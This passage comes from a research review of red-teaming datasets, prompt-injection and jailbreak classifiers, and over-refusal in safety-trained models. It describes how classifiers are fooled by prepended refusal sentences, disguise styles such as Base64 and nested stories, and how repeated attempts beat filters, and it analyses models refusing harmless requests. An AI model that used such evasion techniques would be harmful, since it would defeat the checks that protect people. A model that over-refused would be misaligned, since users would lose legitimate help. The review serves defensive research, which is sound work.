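| The attacker had already received the same text | 8.9% | 23.2% |
| The attacker had already received a near-copy | 10.7% | 14.8% |
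| Other players had used it first, but the attacker had received neither it nor a near-copy | 5.9% | 13.8% |
| The attacker was the first to use it | 74.5% | 48.1% |

Successes here are attacks that made the model grant access directly. Three quarters of all attacks were new, but more than half of the successes used a text with a known predecessor, so a developer who keeps only successful attacks will collect a larger share of copies. Toyer and colleagues' own test set probably has this problem, because they kept only those direct attacks that had succeeded at least once and that players had used against more than one account. They chose this rule because such attacks are more likely to work elsewhere, but it also favours attacks that spread.

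Copying between players also makes an author habit harder to define. One player's favourite phrase can spread through the pool because it works, and by then removing that player's attacks would make little difference. A test that holds out some players, with no other precaution, would also be too easy, since the model may already have seen some of their attacks under other players' names. To prevent this, a researcher would have to keep each player's attacks on one side of the split between training and test data, and do the same with each group of near-copies.

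Abdelnabi and colleagues tried to limit copying between the two phases of their competition by blocking first-phase attacks, and close paraphrases of them, in the second phase. They recommend splitting the data by team and phase so that fewer near-copies end up in both the training and test sets.

### What writer IDs make possible

With an ID for each writer, researchers can measure how much of a dataset comes from a few people, test models on writers who aren't in the training data, and limit the number of attacks from any one person. Without IDs they can still count near-copies, as Golchin and Wetter did, but they can't tell whether ten similar prompts came from one person, which would suggest a habit, or from ten people, which would suggest copying or an effect of the collection procedure.

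Team IDs are less useful than personal ones because a researcher cannot separate one member's habits from another's. LLMail-Inject's teams had about two members on average. Game accounts do not reliably identify individuals either. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis without attacks that players had reused within ten minutes, in case one person was running two accounts.

Some competition organisers release only part of their data, or none of it. Abdelnabi and colleagues list a contest for attacking AI agents that drew 1.8 million attempts, none of which the organisers released. They also list a contest whose organisers released only a subset of the data and described that subset as lower in quality.

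Even with complete IDs, researchers need harmless text by the same person to tell a writer's habits from signs of harmful intent. Tensor Trust has something close, because its players also wrote over 118,000 defences under the same IDs. A phrase that a player uses in both attacks and defences is more likely to be a personal habit than a sign of an attack. In LLMail-Inject, some teams submitted emails without attacks to see how the defences would react. A language model labelled nearly 12,000 emails as containing no attack, although Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that some may contain one.

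## Whether safety-trained models respond to wording or to intent

Golchin and Wetter showed by counting words that AdvBench and HarmBench are full of phrases such as "steal sensitive information". When a request with such a phrase also has a harmful purpose, it's unclear whether a model that refuses it is responding to the wording or to the intent.

To separate the two, researchers need harmless requests that sound alarming and harmful requests that don't:

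| | Alarming words | No alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | A model that relies on wording refuses, which is over-refusal | Either kind of model answers |
| Harmful request | Either kind of model refuses | A model that relies on wording answers, which is a missed attack |

Writing R for a refusal, the effect of wording on harmless requests is

P(R | harmless, alarming) − P(R | harmless, plain)

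and the effect of intent, with the alarming words held constant, is

P(R | harmful, alarming) − P(R | harmless, alarming)

A model that relied only on wording would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while a model that relied only on intent would score 0 and 1. Researchers have to measure both errors in the table, because a model can avoid missing attacks by refusing everything or avoid over-refusing by refusing nothing.

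### Harmless requests that sound harmful

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Many of the harmless prompts use homonyms or figures of speech, as in a question about how to kill a Python process.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) varied harm and alarming words separately in tests on small open models, most with fewer than four billion parameters. Refusal depended mainly on harm, but alarming words had a smaller effect of their own and caused some over-refusal. Because the models were so small, this result is a poor guide to how the leading assistants of late 2026 behave.

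Prompt classifiers make the same mistake. *InjecGuard* (Li, Liu and Xiao, 2024) introduced NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words common in prompt injections. The word "ignore", for example, might appear in a request to ignore spelling mistakes. The accuracy of leading classifiers fell to about 60% on these prompts, not much better than guessing.

Some later detectors do much better on NotInject, but often because they rarely flag anything. Wu and Maslowski (2025), in *CourtGuard*, asked three small general-purpose models to decide whether a prompt was an injection, using two methods. In one, each model decided directly. In the other, the model argued separately that the prompt was harmless and that it was an attack, then gave a verdict after reading both arguments. They tested both methods on NotInject and on 5,000 real attacks from the LLMail-Inject competition.

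| Model and method | Harmless NotInject prompts passed | LLMail-Inject attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, direct | 58% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B, after both arguments | 74% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 8B, direct | 91% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 8B, after both arguments | 95% | 15% |
| Phi-4-mini, direct | 99% | 17% |
| Phi-4-mini, after both arguments | 99% | 26% |

Phi-4-mini passed almost every harmless prompt but also let through at least 74% of the attacks. Its NotInject score alone would make it look like the best judge of intent in the table. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 may have a similar weakness. According to *Prompt Guard*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, the model wrongly flagged only 3% of NotInject prompts but reached an F1 of 0.24 on another set of prompt injections, so it probably missed most of them.

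### How safety training can cause over-refusal

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced some over-refusal to the harmful requests that developers use for training, which also contain harmless material. For example, one request asks how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. A model trained to refuse it may also learn to refuse questions about filing cabinets.

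To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. The request about the filing cabinet became a question about how to retrieve documents from one legally and securely. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o did not refuse to answer it.

They then trained a version of Llama 3 8B that someone had already altered to remove most of its refusals. It refused 4% of the rewritten requests before this training and all of them after training only on harmful requests paired with refusals. That result is weak evidence about wording, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything. A more informative version was also trained on harmless instructions, which accounted for 80% of the training objective, and it still refused 71% of the rewritten requests.

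GPT-4o also paraphrased these requests in three steps, each less like the original than the last. The model trained on both kinds of data refused less often as the requests moved away from its training data, with refusal rates of 71%, 64% and 45%. But the last step also dropped details, such as the filing cabinet, so it changed the requests' meaning as well as their wording.

Xue and colleagues then used the rewritten requests as the harmless part of the training data. The Llama model refused 1% of school maths problems after training with only 248 of these requests, compared with 96% after training with about 22,000 general instructions. Its refusals of harmless prompts designed to provoke over-refusal fell from nearly 100% to 59%, but it had refused only 17% of them before any of this training. It also complied with more harmful requests, an average of 4.4% across three benchmarks, up from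 0.5%.

No developer would release an assistant that refused 96% of maths problems, so these figures can't be typical of commercial models. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can misclassify a reply that apologises and then helps. Even so, their remedy works like the hate-speech analysts' small edits on *Dynabench*, by putting the same incidental wording under both labels.

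### Harmful requests that don't sound harmful

Golchin and Wetter tested the opposite error and found that models that refused most benchmark requests complied with most reworded versions of them.

This result doesn't isolate the effect of the alarming words, because the rewording also changed other parts of the requests. A better test would add a version of each request that keeps the alarming words but makes all the other changes. If models refused that version, the words would be the likely reason, whereas if they complied, something else in the rewording must have mattered.

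Compliance also has two possible explanations. The model may refuse only when a request contains an alarming word, or it may have misjudged the request's intent. Any model has to infer intent from text, which is harder when the text is less explicit. A person might also miss the intent behind some of the same requests.

The measurement is less of a problem, although GPT-5.1 both reworded the requests and judged the replies, so its mistakes could have affected both steps. When three experts checked 100 replies for safety, GPT-5.1's judgments matched their majority's 90% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other only 82% of the time. Errors of that size could shift the results somewhat, but they couldn't turn a small rate of compliance into a large one.

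It is less clear how far the result applies to current models. The tests included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which newer models have since replaced. Golchin and Wetter also turned reasoning off or set it to low wherever they could, because they thought the task didn't require advanced reasoning. But reasoning may help a model work out what someone wants from an indirect request. Their employer, a data-labelling company, also stands to gain if developers come to distrust existing datasets.

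### When a refusal phrase looks like safety

Some safety classifiers check a model's replies instead of the user's prompts, and a phrase that sounds safe can mislead them. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets for training such classifiers. None of the 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix is labeled harmful. In GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.6%) are labeled harmful.

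A classifier trained on either dataset could therefore learn that a reply containing a refusal is safe. But a reply can include a refusal and still provide the harmful material. Feng and colleagues took 282 harmful replies and added a refusal sentence to the beginning of each. As a control, they did the same with sentences that weren't refusals, such as a statement about the capital of France. They tried three sentences of each kind and counted a failure if at least one of them changed the classifier's verdict from harmful to harmless.

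| Classifier | Source of its training data | Failures with refusal sentences | Failures with control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

These are percentages of all 282 harmful replies, including those the classifier missed even when unaltered. WildGuard caught only 67% of the unaltered replies, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of its correct classifications.

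This is the clearest case in this section of a model relying on wording, because the harmful content stayed the same and the control sentences had much less effect. But the cue is more than a keyword. The words "I cannot" alone made WildGuard fail on 5% of the replies, and a complete refusal sentence beginning with them made it fail on 21%. The classifier seems to have learned to recognise refusals quite well, and then to treat them as evidence about whether the reply is harmful.

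The comparison between datasets is less conclusive. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe replies that explain a danger or offer other help, so its safe replies are more varied. That may explain why the Aegis2 classifiers did better, but they also differ from the others in size and base model. Among classifiers of the same family, smaller versions were usually more vulnerable, by 6 to 7 percentage points on average.

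Feng and colleagues also found a way to weaken the shortcut without retraining. In seven classifiers, they switched off at most 9% of the internal components. On the same 282 replies, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the classifiers still recognised genuine refusals about as well as before. Recognising a refusal and treating it as proof of safety therefore depend partly on different components.

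### The opening words of a model's own answer

Wording can affect refusals even when the request stays the same. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied the base model of Olmo-3-7B, the version from before its developers trained it to act as an assistant. They supplied the first few words or punctuation marks of its answers to XSTest prompts and let it write the rest.

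When the answer began with "I'm sorry", the model tended to refuse harmless and harmful requests alike. Two other openings used the word "Okay" and differed only in punctuation and spacing. The model gave harmful answers to 42.4% of the harmful prompts with one and 0.2% with the other. With the second, its refusals were also closer to those of the finished Olmo assistants, which refuse more selectively.

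Wang, Dravid and colleagues think the model learned these associations from its training data. Their best evidence is an experiment in which they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout part of the training data and retrained the model. When they began the retrained model's answers with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of a set of maths problems, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the original data. An arbitrary word had become a cue for careful reasoning because of the contexts in which it appeared during training.

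For refusals, they compared the model's internal states with its states when it read different kinds of training documents, instead of running the same experiment. After "I'm sorry", the states became more like those for texts containing refusals, as expected. But both "Okay" openings made the states more like those for worked examples of reasoning, even though the two openings led to very different rates of harmful answers. Similarity to the training data therefore doesn't explain the most dramatic difference they found.

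### Whether models also represent harm

None of these results means that models detect only words. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked inside versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 for a representation of harm distinct from the decision to refuse. They recorded each model's internal state at the end of the user's request and again at the end of the standard text that follows it, just before the answer begins.

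At the first point, the states clustered by whether the request was harmful. The state for a harmless request that the model would wrongly refuse was closer to those for other harmless requests than to those for harmful ones. At the second point, the states clustered by whether the model was about to refuse, and the state for the same request was closer to those for refused requests. In these cases, the model seems to have represented the request as harmless and refused it anyway.

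Zhao and colleagues also changed the states directly. They calculated the average difference between the states for harmful and harmless requests, which they call the harmfulness direction, and added it to the states for harmless requests. They did the same with a separate refusal direction. When the models simply responded to the requests, both changes made them refuse more often, so the refusals couldn't show whether the two directions had different meanings.

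The researchers therefore asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is better evidence than the grouping alone, because changing the representation of harm changed the model's stated judgement. *HARC* (2026) also reports separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

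A model that represents intent correctly could still over-refuse if a later step in its processing responds to wording. Refusal rates can't show whether this has happened. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that the two faults need opposite remedies. A developer needs to repair the link between representation and behavior if the model represents harm correctly but fails to act on it, and needs more or better safety data if the representation itself is poor.

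### Why the internal evidence is disputed

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that researchers have mistaken patterns of wording for representations of harm. They tested probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states to find out what information those states contain. The probes separated malicious from harmless prompts with over 98% accuracy on the datasets used in training, but did much worse on other datasets. A basic classifier that only counted words and short phrases also reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the familiar datasets.

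They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts but keep the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts to change their structure, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Alarming words also misled the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts as malicious.

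This is strong evidence that the probes relied on sentence structure and alarming words, but weaker evidence about the models. A probe learns whatever best separates its training prompts, and here the malicious and harmless prompts came from different datasets with different formats. Even if a model represents both format and harm, the probe may use the format and ignore the harm. A better test would train the probe on the bomb and bread questions together, so that only harm could separate them.

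The same objection partly applies to Zhao and colleagues, who also calculated their harmfulness direction by comparing two sets of requests. Their question about harm makes it less likely that they found only a difference in format. But in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a LessWrong post about the same research, they report that the harmfulness direction may vary between categories of risk, which is hard to reconcile with a single general concept of harm. They also leave open whether safety training teaches models what harm is or mainly teaches them to refuse.

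A probe that Kwon trained on AdvBench and ordinary instructions learned something about harm, but also a good deal about AdvBench's phrasing. It flagged only 12% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so alarming words alone rarely triggered it. But on a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was 0.97 for AdvBench prompts and 0.49 for XSTest's harmful ones. When Kwon added harmful prompts from other sources to the training data, the probe flagged 64% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

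### Whether reasoning about the request helps

If models represent harm but don't always act on that representation, teaching them to explain their decisions might help. Some developers go further and train models to reason about a written safety policy before they answer. Such training could reduce both needless refusals and harmful answers, because a policy can explain why a question about killing a computer process is harmless and why an indirect request for something dangerous isn't. These studies provide only indirect evidence, since none of them tests that kind of training.

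The closest test is *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which compares models trained on bare refusals, on explanations of why a request is a problem, and on both. Models trained only on explanations refused fewer harmless requests than the others did. This held with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples. One reason may be that an explanation has to mention what is wrong with the particular request, while a stock refusal is the same for every request. But the comparison covers only over-refusal, and a model could also over-refuse less because it had become more permissive.

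The base-model experiment offers a hint about both errors. Wang, Dravid and colleagues originally selected the "Okay" opening because it made the model better at maths, but it also produced very few harmful answers. In their examples, the model thought about each request before answering. It planned an explanation for the Python question but recognised a harmful request as illegal. However, it had no policy to consult, and the examples come from a single small model.

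Other results show that writing out reasoning isn't enough. GuardReasoner explains its verdicts before giving them, yet refusal sentences still caused it to misjudge 16% to 22% of harmful replies. Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning also explains its verdicts, but it misjudged only 5%. The main difference may be their training data, since a model can learn to write explanations that follow a shortcut. When Wu and Maslowski asked models to consider both sides, this mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. Gemma and Llama passed more harmless prompts but missed many more attacks.

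### Whose wording it is

A model that clearly relies on a phrase did not necessarily learn to do so from a particular author. The phrase may be one red-teamer's habit, but it may also come from instructions that every writer followed, from a language model that drafted the prompts, or from ordinary text used to train the model before any safety training. A model could learn to associate "kill" with harm from that earlier text, for example, because people everywhere use the word to talk about violence.

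Refusal phrases misled WildGuard because of the way developers build such datasets. They often have safety-trained models write the harmless replies and models without safety training write the harmful ones, so almost every refusal gets a harmless label. By the definitions used so far, this is an artifact of the procedure. The effect of "Okay" on Olmo arose before safety training, so red-teamers probably didn't cause it.

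Xue and colleagues' results are more compatible with models learning attack writers' habits. The harmless parts of an attack include incidental details chosen by its writer, so if one prolific red-teamer often wrote about filing cabinets, a model might learn to refuse questions about them. But they also include openings such as "Can you help me", which almost anyone might write. Xue and colleagues did not identify the writers, so their experiment doesn't show whether models learned personal habits or common phrasing.

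Tests such as XSTest and NotInject would also miss many author habits, because they use words that would sound suspicious in anyone's prompt. If a red-teamer opened every training attack with a story about a late grandfather, a model could learn to refuse such stories and still pass both tests, since the stories contain no suspicious words. To detect that, a researcher would need to know who wrote the training attacks, identify phrases typical of particular writers, and put those phrases into harmless requests.

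## Whether protection holds against writers outside the pool

A model that relies on its writers' habits should do worse on attacks by other people, and a developer can test for that without knowing what the habits are. Nie and colleagues kept some writers' statements out of their training data, which makes this test possible. Later studies of safety filters and chatbots have mostly held out whole datasets or styles of attack instead, so their test attacks differ from the training data in more than who wrote them.

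### The writers reserved for testing

Nie and colleagues reserved these writers because Geva and colleagues had found that models can learn annotators' habits. They scored each model on all 3,200 test statements, and again on the reserved writers' alone. They call the differences negligible and conclude that their models "do not over-rely on annotator's writing styles". The table shows the percentage of statements that two of the models classified correctly.

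| Training data | RoBERTa, all writers | RoBERTa, reserved writers | BERT, all writers | BERT, reserved writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets only | 32.8 | 33.7 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| With round 1 | 35.8 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| With rounds 1 and 2 | 43.7 | 41.4 | 44.6 | 43.2 |
| With all three rounds | 53.7 | 49.7 | 50.5 | 46.3 |

Guessing would score about 33%. The models started so low because every statement in the test set had fooled a target model, which was a version of BERT or RoBERTa.

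The four-point gap in the last row is more substantial when compared with the models' gains. Nie and colleagues do not make this calculation, but from these figures, the new data improved RoBERTa's score by 20.9 points on all writers and by 16.0 on the reserved ones, so about three quarters of the gain carried over to new people. For BERT, the gains were 30.7 and 26.4 points, so 86% carried over. Neither model did noticeably worse on the reserved writers at the start. The gap appeared as the models trained on more of the other writers' statements, as one would expect if they were learning those writers' habits.

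The share that carried over could be lower than this, because the full test set includes the reserved writers' statements. Nie and colleagues don't say how many. If the reserved writers wrote half of the test set, RoBERTa would have gained 25.8 points on the familiar writers' statements, and 62% of that gain would have carried over to the reserved writers' statements.

The reserved writers may also have contributed more to some rounds than to others, and the rounds differ in content. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) analysed 3,200 statements from a companion set. Numbers mattered to the answer in 40.8% of the statements from round 1, 38.5% from round 2 and 20.3% from round 3.

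A rough check using the published scores indicates that the mix of rounds alone can't explain the gap, although differences in difficulty within a round still could. On the three rounds, RoBERTa scored 54.0%, 24.2% and 22.4% before training on the new data and 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% afterwards. If the reserved writers' statements were as hard as everyone else's within each round, any mix of rounds that gives 33.7% before training would give between 54.9% and 56.8% afterwards, well above the actual 49.7%.

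The same figures imply that RoBERTa's overall score after training was 55.0%, not 53.7%, so one of the published numbers is probably a misprint. If the score was 55.0%, the share of the gain that carried over would be 72%.

Chance is harder to rule out. If the reserved writers wrote 500 of the test statements, the sampling error on a score near 50% would be more than two points. A third model, XLNet, also scored lower on the reserved writers' statements (52.0%, compared with 55.1% overall), but it was tested on the same statements as the other two, so its result adds little evidence against chance.

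A gain that carries over to new writers isn't necessarily a gain in understanding, because patterns that the procedure creates carry over too. Nie and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa on the statements without the passages. It scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, almost as much as the RoBERTa trained on both. They attribute the small difference to the difficulty of the test, which is plausible, since every statement had to fool a strong model. But the scores without passages are well above chance, so the wording must have contained clues. Comparing those scores for the reserved writers and the others would show whether the clues were specific to individual writers, but they don't report that comparison.

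### Holding out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the AI security company Zenity asked how well prompt classifiers work on datasets they have never seen. He combined 18 datasets into a collection of 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Each prompt was run through a language model, and a simple classifier used the model's internal state at the end of the prompt to decide whether the prompt was malicious.

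Fomin first tested the classifier with the usual random splits, then ran a leave-one-dataset-out test for each dataset. He treated two datasets from similar password-guessing games as one, which left 17.

Fomin measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, AUC was 0.996 on random splits and 0.912 on unseen datasets, so the chance of ranking a pair wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, he reports that AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

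The average hides large differences between datasets. Six of them come with official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy with and without the rest of the dataset in training:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy when training includes the dataset | Accuracy when training leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
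| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples, and Deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so small differences mean little. The larger differences show that the problem isn't limited to datasets with a single label, since Jayavibhav has the largest gap and contains equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts.

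Even this test can overstate protection when a similar dataset remains in the training data. The classifier caught 91% of AdvBench's prompts without having trained on AdvBench, but it had trained on HarmBench, which also consists of direct requests for harmful material. When Fomin left both out of training, average accuracy on the two fell from 71% to 45%.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from the classifier's cut-off score rather than from what it learned. By default, the classifier flags any prompt that scores above 0.5. On the unseen datasets, a cut-off of 0.01 would have raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.85, because the classifier gave many attacks low scores that were still higher than those of most harmless prompts. But a developer could not have known this in advance, and the best cut-off for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

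Datasets differ in more than who wrote them, so these results can't show how much of the loss comes from new writers. Leaving out LLMail-Inject, for example, removes its participants along with a particular email format and goal. The test does show that a near-perfect score on a random split is a poor guide to performance on prompts that someone else collected, and unfamiliar writers are one possible reason among several.

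### Why the shortcuts were hard to remove

Datasets are certainly easy to tell apart. A second classifier could name the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, when guessing would be right about 5.6% of the time. To find out which clues the main classifier was using, Fomin broke the language model's internal state into many separate features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The classifier gives each feature j a weight wⱼ. He then retrained it without each dataset i in turn and calculated how much of the weight remained in the worst case:

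rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Here wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the weight after retraining without dataset i. He calls rⱼ the feature's retention. Suppose the weight of a feature that responds to email formatting is 2.0 with all the datasets and 0.4 without LLMail-Inject, and changes less when any other dataset is removed. The feature's retention is 0.2, so most of its apparent value depended on one dataset. A negative retention means that removing the dataset turns the feature from evidence of an attack into evidence of harmlessness, or the reverse.

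Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin classed them as shortcuts. This share depends heavily on the cutoff, falling to 14% at 0.3 and rising to 56% at 0.7.

Removing these shortcuts changed the classifier's average AUC on the datasets with both labels by only 0.1 point. Fomin attributes this to the classifier relying instead on other features that carried much the same information. He therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts he identified cause the drop on unseen datasets.

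He also tried seven standard corrections, six with Llama 3.1 8B and the last with Gemma 3 27B:

| Correction | Change on unseen datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Training against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the internal state that best identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting them by the inverse of its square root | −0.5 |
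| Balancing the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Removing 22 shortcut features | +0.7 |

None of the corrections came close to closing the gap. The second correction, which removed the directions that identify datasets, raised accuracy on LLMail-Inject by 21 points but lowered it by 34 on InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. This correction is the most informative because removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a dataset evidently also helps to identify attacks.

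The same difficulty could arise with individual writers. If one red-teamer wrote most of the requests for poison recipes, a developer who removed every trace of that person's writing from the model might also remove some of its information about poison.

### A filter that learned from hired attackers

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) worked on a much narrower task. A language model wrote the next sentence of a story, and a filter had to block any sentence in which someone got hurt. The filter was a version of DeBERTa with 304 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Contractors wrote stories containing injuries that the filter missed. The researchers then retrained the filter on those stories, on paraphrases by GPT-3, and on attacks that contractors wrote with a tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected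 the filter's score and suggested replacements.

The measure of robustness was how long contractors needed to find a new failure. The average rose from 13 minutes against the original filter to 26 against the final one when contractors had the tool, and from 20 to 44 when they didn't. Contractors didn't know which version they were attacking, and in the main comparison they were randomly assigned a version each day, so differences in skill can't easily explain the result.

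But the final attackers may not have been new. Ziegler and colleagues call both them and the people who wrote the training attacks "our contractors", and never mention recruiting anyone else for the final test. Some or all of the final attackers had probably helped to train the filter. If so, their old tricks still worked on the original version but no longer worked on the final one, and the doubling shows that the filter became harder for those people to fool. A newcomer with other tricks might have found less difference in how hard the two versions were to fool.

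Ziegler and colleagues provide a little evidence about a writer outside the pool. Their contractors' successful attacks mostly involved indirect or ambiguous injuries, such as a mention of a past death. One of the researchers spent about an hour with the same tool and got the final filter to accept a sentence in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly. Ziegler and colleagues call it a serious limitation that the failures they find depend so much on who is looking. But the researcher's sentence is a single example from someone who knew the system well and was looking for a blatant failure, while the contractors needed only a valid one.

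A few months later, Redwood Research, which ran the project, published a more critical account, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the filter recognising "telltale signs" of the contractors' attacks and flagging similar text more readily, without getting better at spotting injuries elsewhere. Many contractors had found simple tactics and kept reusing them, and the team had updated the filter only once while collecting attacks with the tool.

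One of their follow-up checks fits this suspicion. The filter blocked any text it scored as even 0.2% likely to contain an injury, and at that threshold it caught most attacks of the kinds it had trained on. But it gave over 99% of the tool-assisted attacks in its validation set less than a 50% chance of containing an injury. It had learned to score these attacks high enough to block most of them, but not to recognize the injuries in them. Redwood Research attributes this to the model's small size, so a larger one might have learned more from the same data.

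The team's proposed remedy was to retrain the filter after every small batch of attacks, as supporters of repeated rounds recommend, but they did not test it.

### Attack styles that were missing from training

More recent studies use larger models, but they usually hold out styles of attack instead of writers. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, report clear success. They gathered 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets and disguised them in 20 styles, such as a story within a story or a question in the past tense. The resulting collection, Egida, has 61,830 prompts.

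They then split the styles and the topics each into a training group and a test group. The training prompts covered topics such as violence and cybercrime, while the test prompts covered weapons, drugs, non-violent crime and health. The test styles included several that had worked especially well on the original models. Two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Qwen 2.5 trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and learned to prefer the safe one.

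After training, attacks in unseen styles on unseen topics succeeded 10% to 30% less often. For most models, the first 2,000 training examples produced most of the improvement. Increasing the number of styles from one to twelve made little difference, which is hard to explain if the models had only memorised what each style looks like.

The models could also have improved by refusing more requests in general. None of the training requests was harmless, so nothing in the data discouraged over-refusal. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues checked for this with harmless prompts that sound harmful. Three of the four models refused about as many as before, so greater caution probably doesn't explain their improvement. The larger Llama was the safest model after training, but its refusal rate on the harmless prompts rose above 20%.

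The training and test data were also not fully separate. The underlying requests in both came from the same nine datasets, so many of the same people, and the same language models, probably wrote requests for both. Three of the disguises came from one project, ReNeLLM, with two used in the training data and the third in the test. Egida therefore provides good evidence that refusals can extend to new disguises and subjects, but little evidence about whether they extend to requests from new writers.

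Filters have had mixed results with unfamiliar styles. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested LlamaGuard-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, on 100 unsafe prompts and three disguised versions of each. The disguises were Base64 encoding, a piece of computer code and a ready-made template. The classifier blocked 72% of the plain prompts and a substantially smaller share of the disguised ones. A filter can evidently fail on a new style even when the request and its original writer stay the same. Some of these failures may have happened only because the classifier couldn't read the encoded text.

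*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) reports better results for FrameShield, a detector that uses a language model's internal state. It was nearly as accurate on attacks with goals absent from its calibration data as on those with familiar goals. But a new goal is a smaller change than a new style, because the attacker can disguise a new goal in the same way as a familiar one.

The results also depend on how researchers define a style. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) trained a detector on all types of attack but one and tested it on the missing type, repeating this for five types. The researchers labelled only some of the attacks themselves and used a classifier to assign types to the rest. If the classifier assigned an attack to the wrong type, the training data could include attacks very similar to the test attacks, which would make the detector look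 better than it is.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, start from the assumption that filters will keep failing on new methods, and try to notice when a new method arrives. They compare each incoming attack x with stored examples from every known source k, where a source is an attack method used against a particular model. The value pₖ(x) is roughly the share of source k's examples that are at least as unusual for that source as x is. Over the last ten attacks, the evidence that none of the known sources produced them is

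C = minₖ (1/10) Σ −log pₖ(x)

C is a minimum, so it stays low as long as one known source explains the attacks well. If C stays above a limit for three attacks in a row, the system sends everything after them for closer review.

This version detected 46% of unseen sources, compared with 65% for a version that uses the whole history of attacks. Adding either version to an existing filter caught another 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that had originally succeeded. The method needs several attacks from the same source, so it would not help against someone who sends only one prompt. New sources are also harder to detect when they resemble known ones, so a new writer who uses a familiar method would often go undetected. This matters only if the filter also depends on the familiar writers' phrasing.

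### New writers and attackers who adapt

A new writer has different habits from the writers in the pool but needn't know anything about the defence. An adaptive attacker watches what the defence blocks and changes the next attempt accordingly. The same person is often both, but the two cause different problems, and success against one is weak evidence of protection against the other.

Suppose a filter catches 95% of new writers' attacks, about as many as it catches from familiar writers. By the definition used so far, it is robust. If it misses a share m of attacks and someone makes k attempts, each with the same independent chance of success, the probability that at least one gets through is

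1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding (m = 5%) and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is 64%. Real attempts aren't independent. People who keep rewording the same blocked idea will do worse than this, and people who learn from each refusal will do better.

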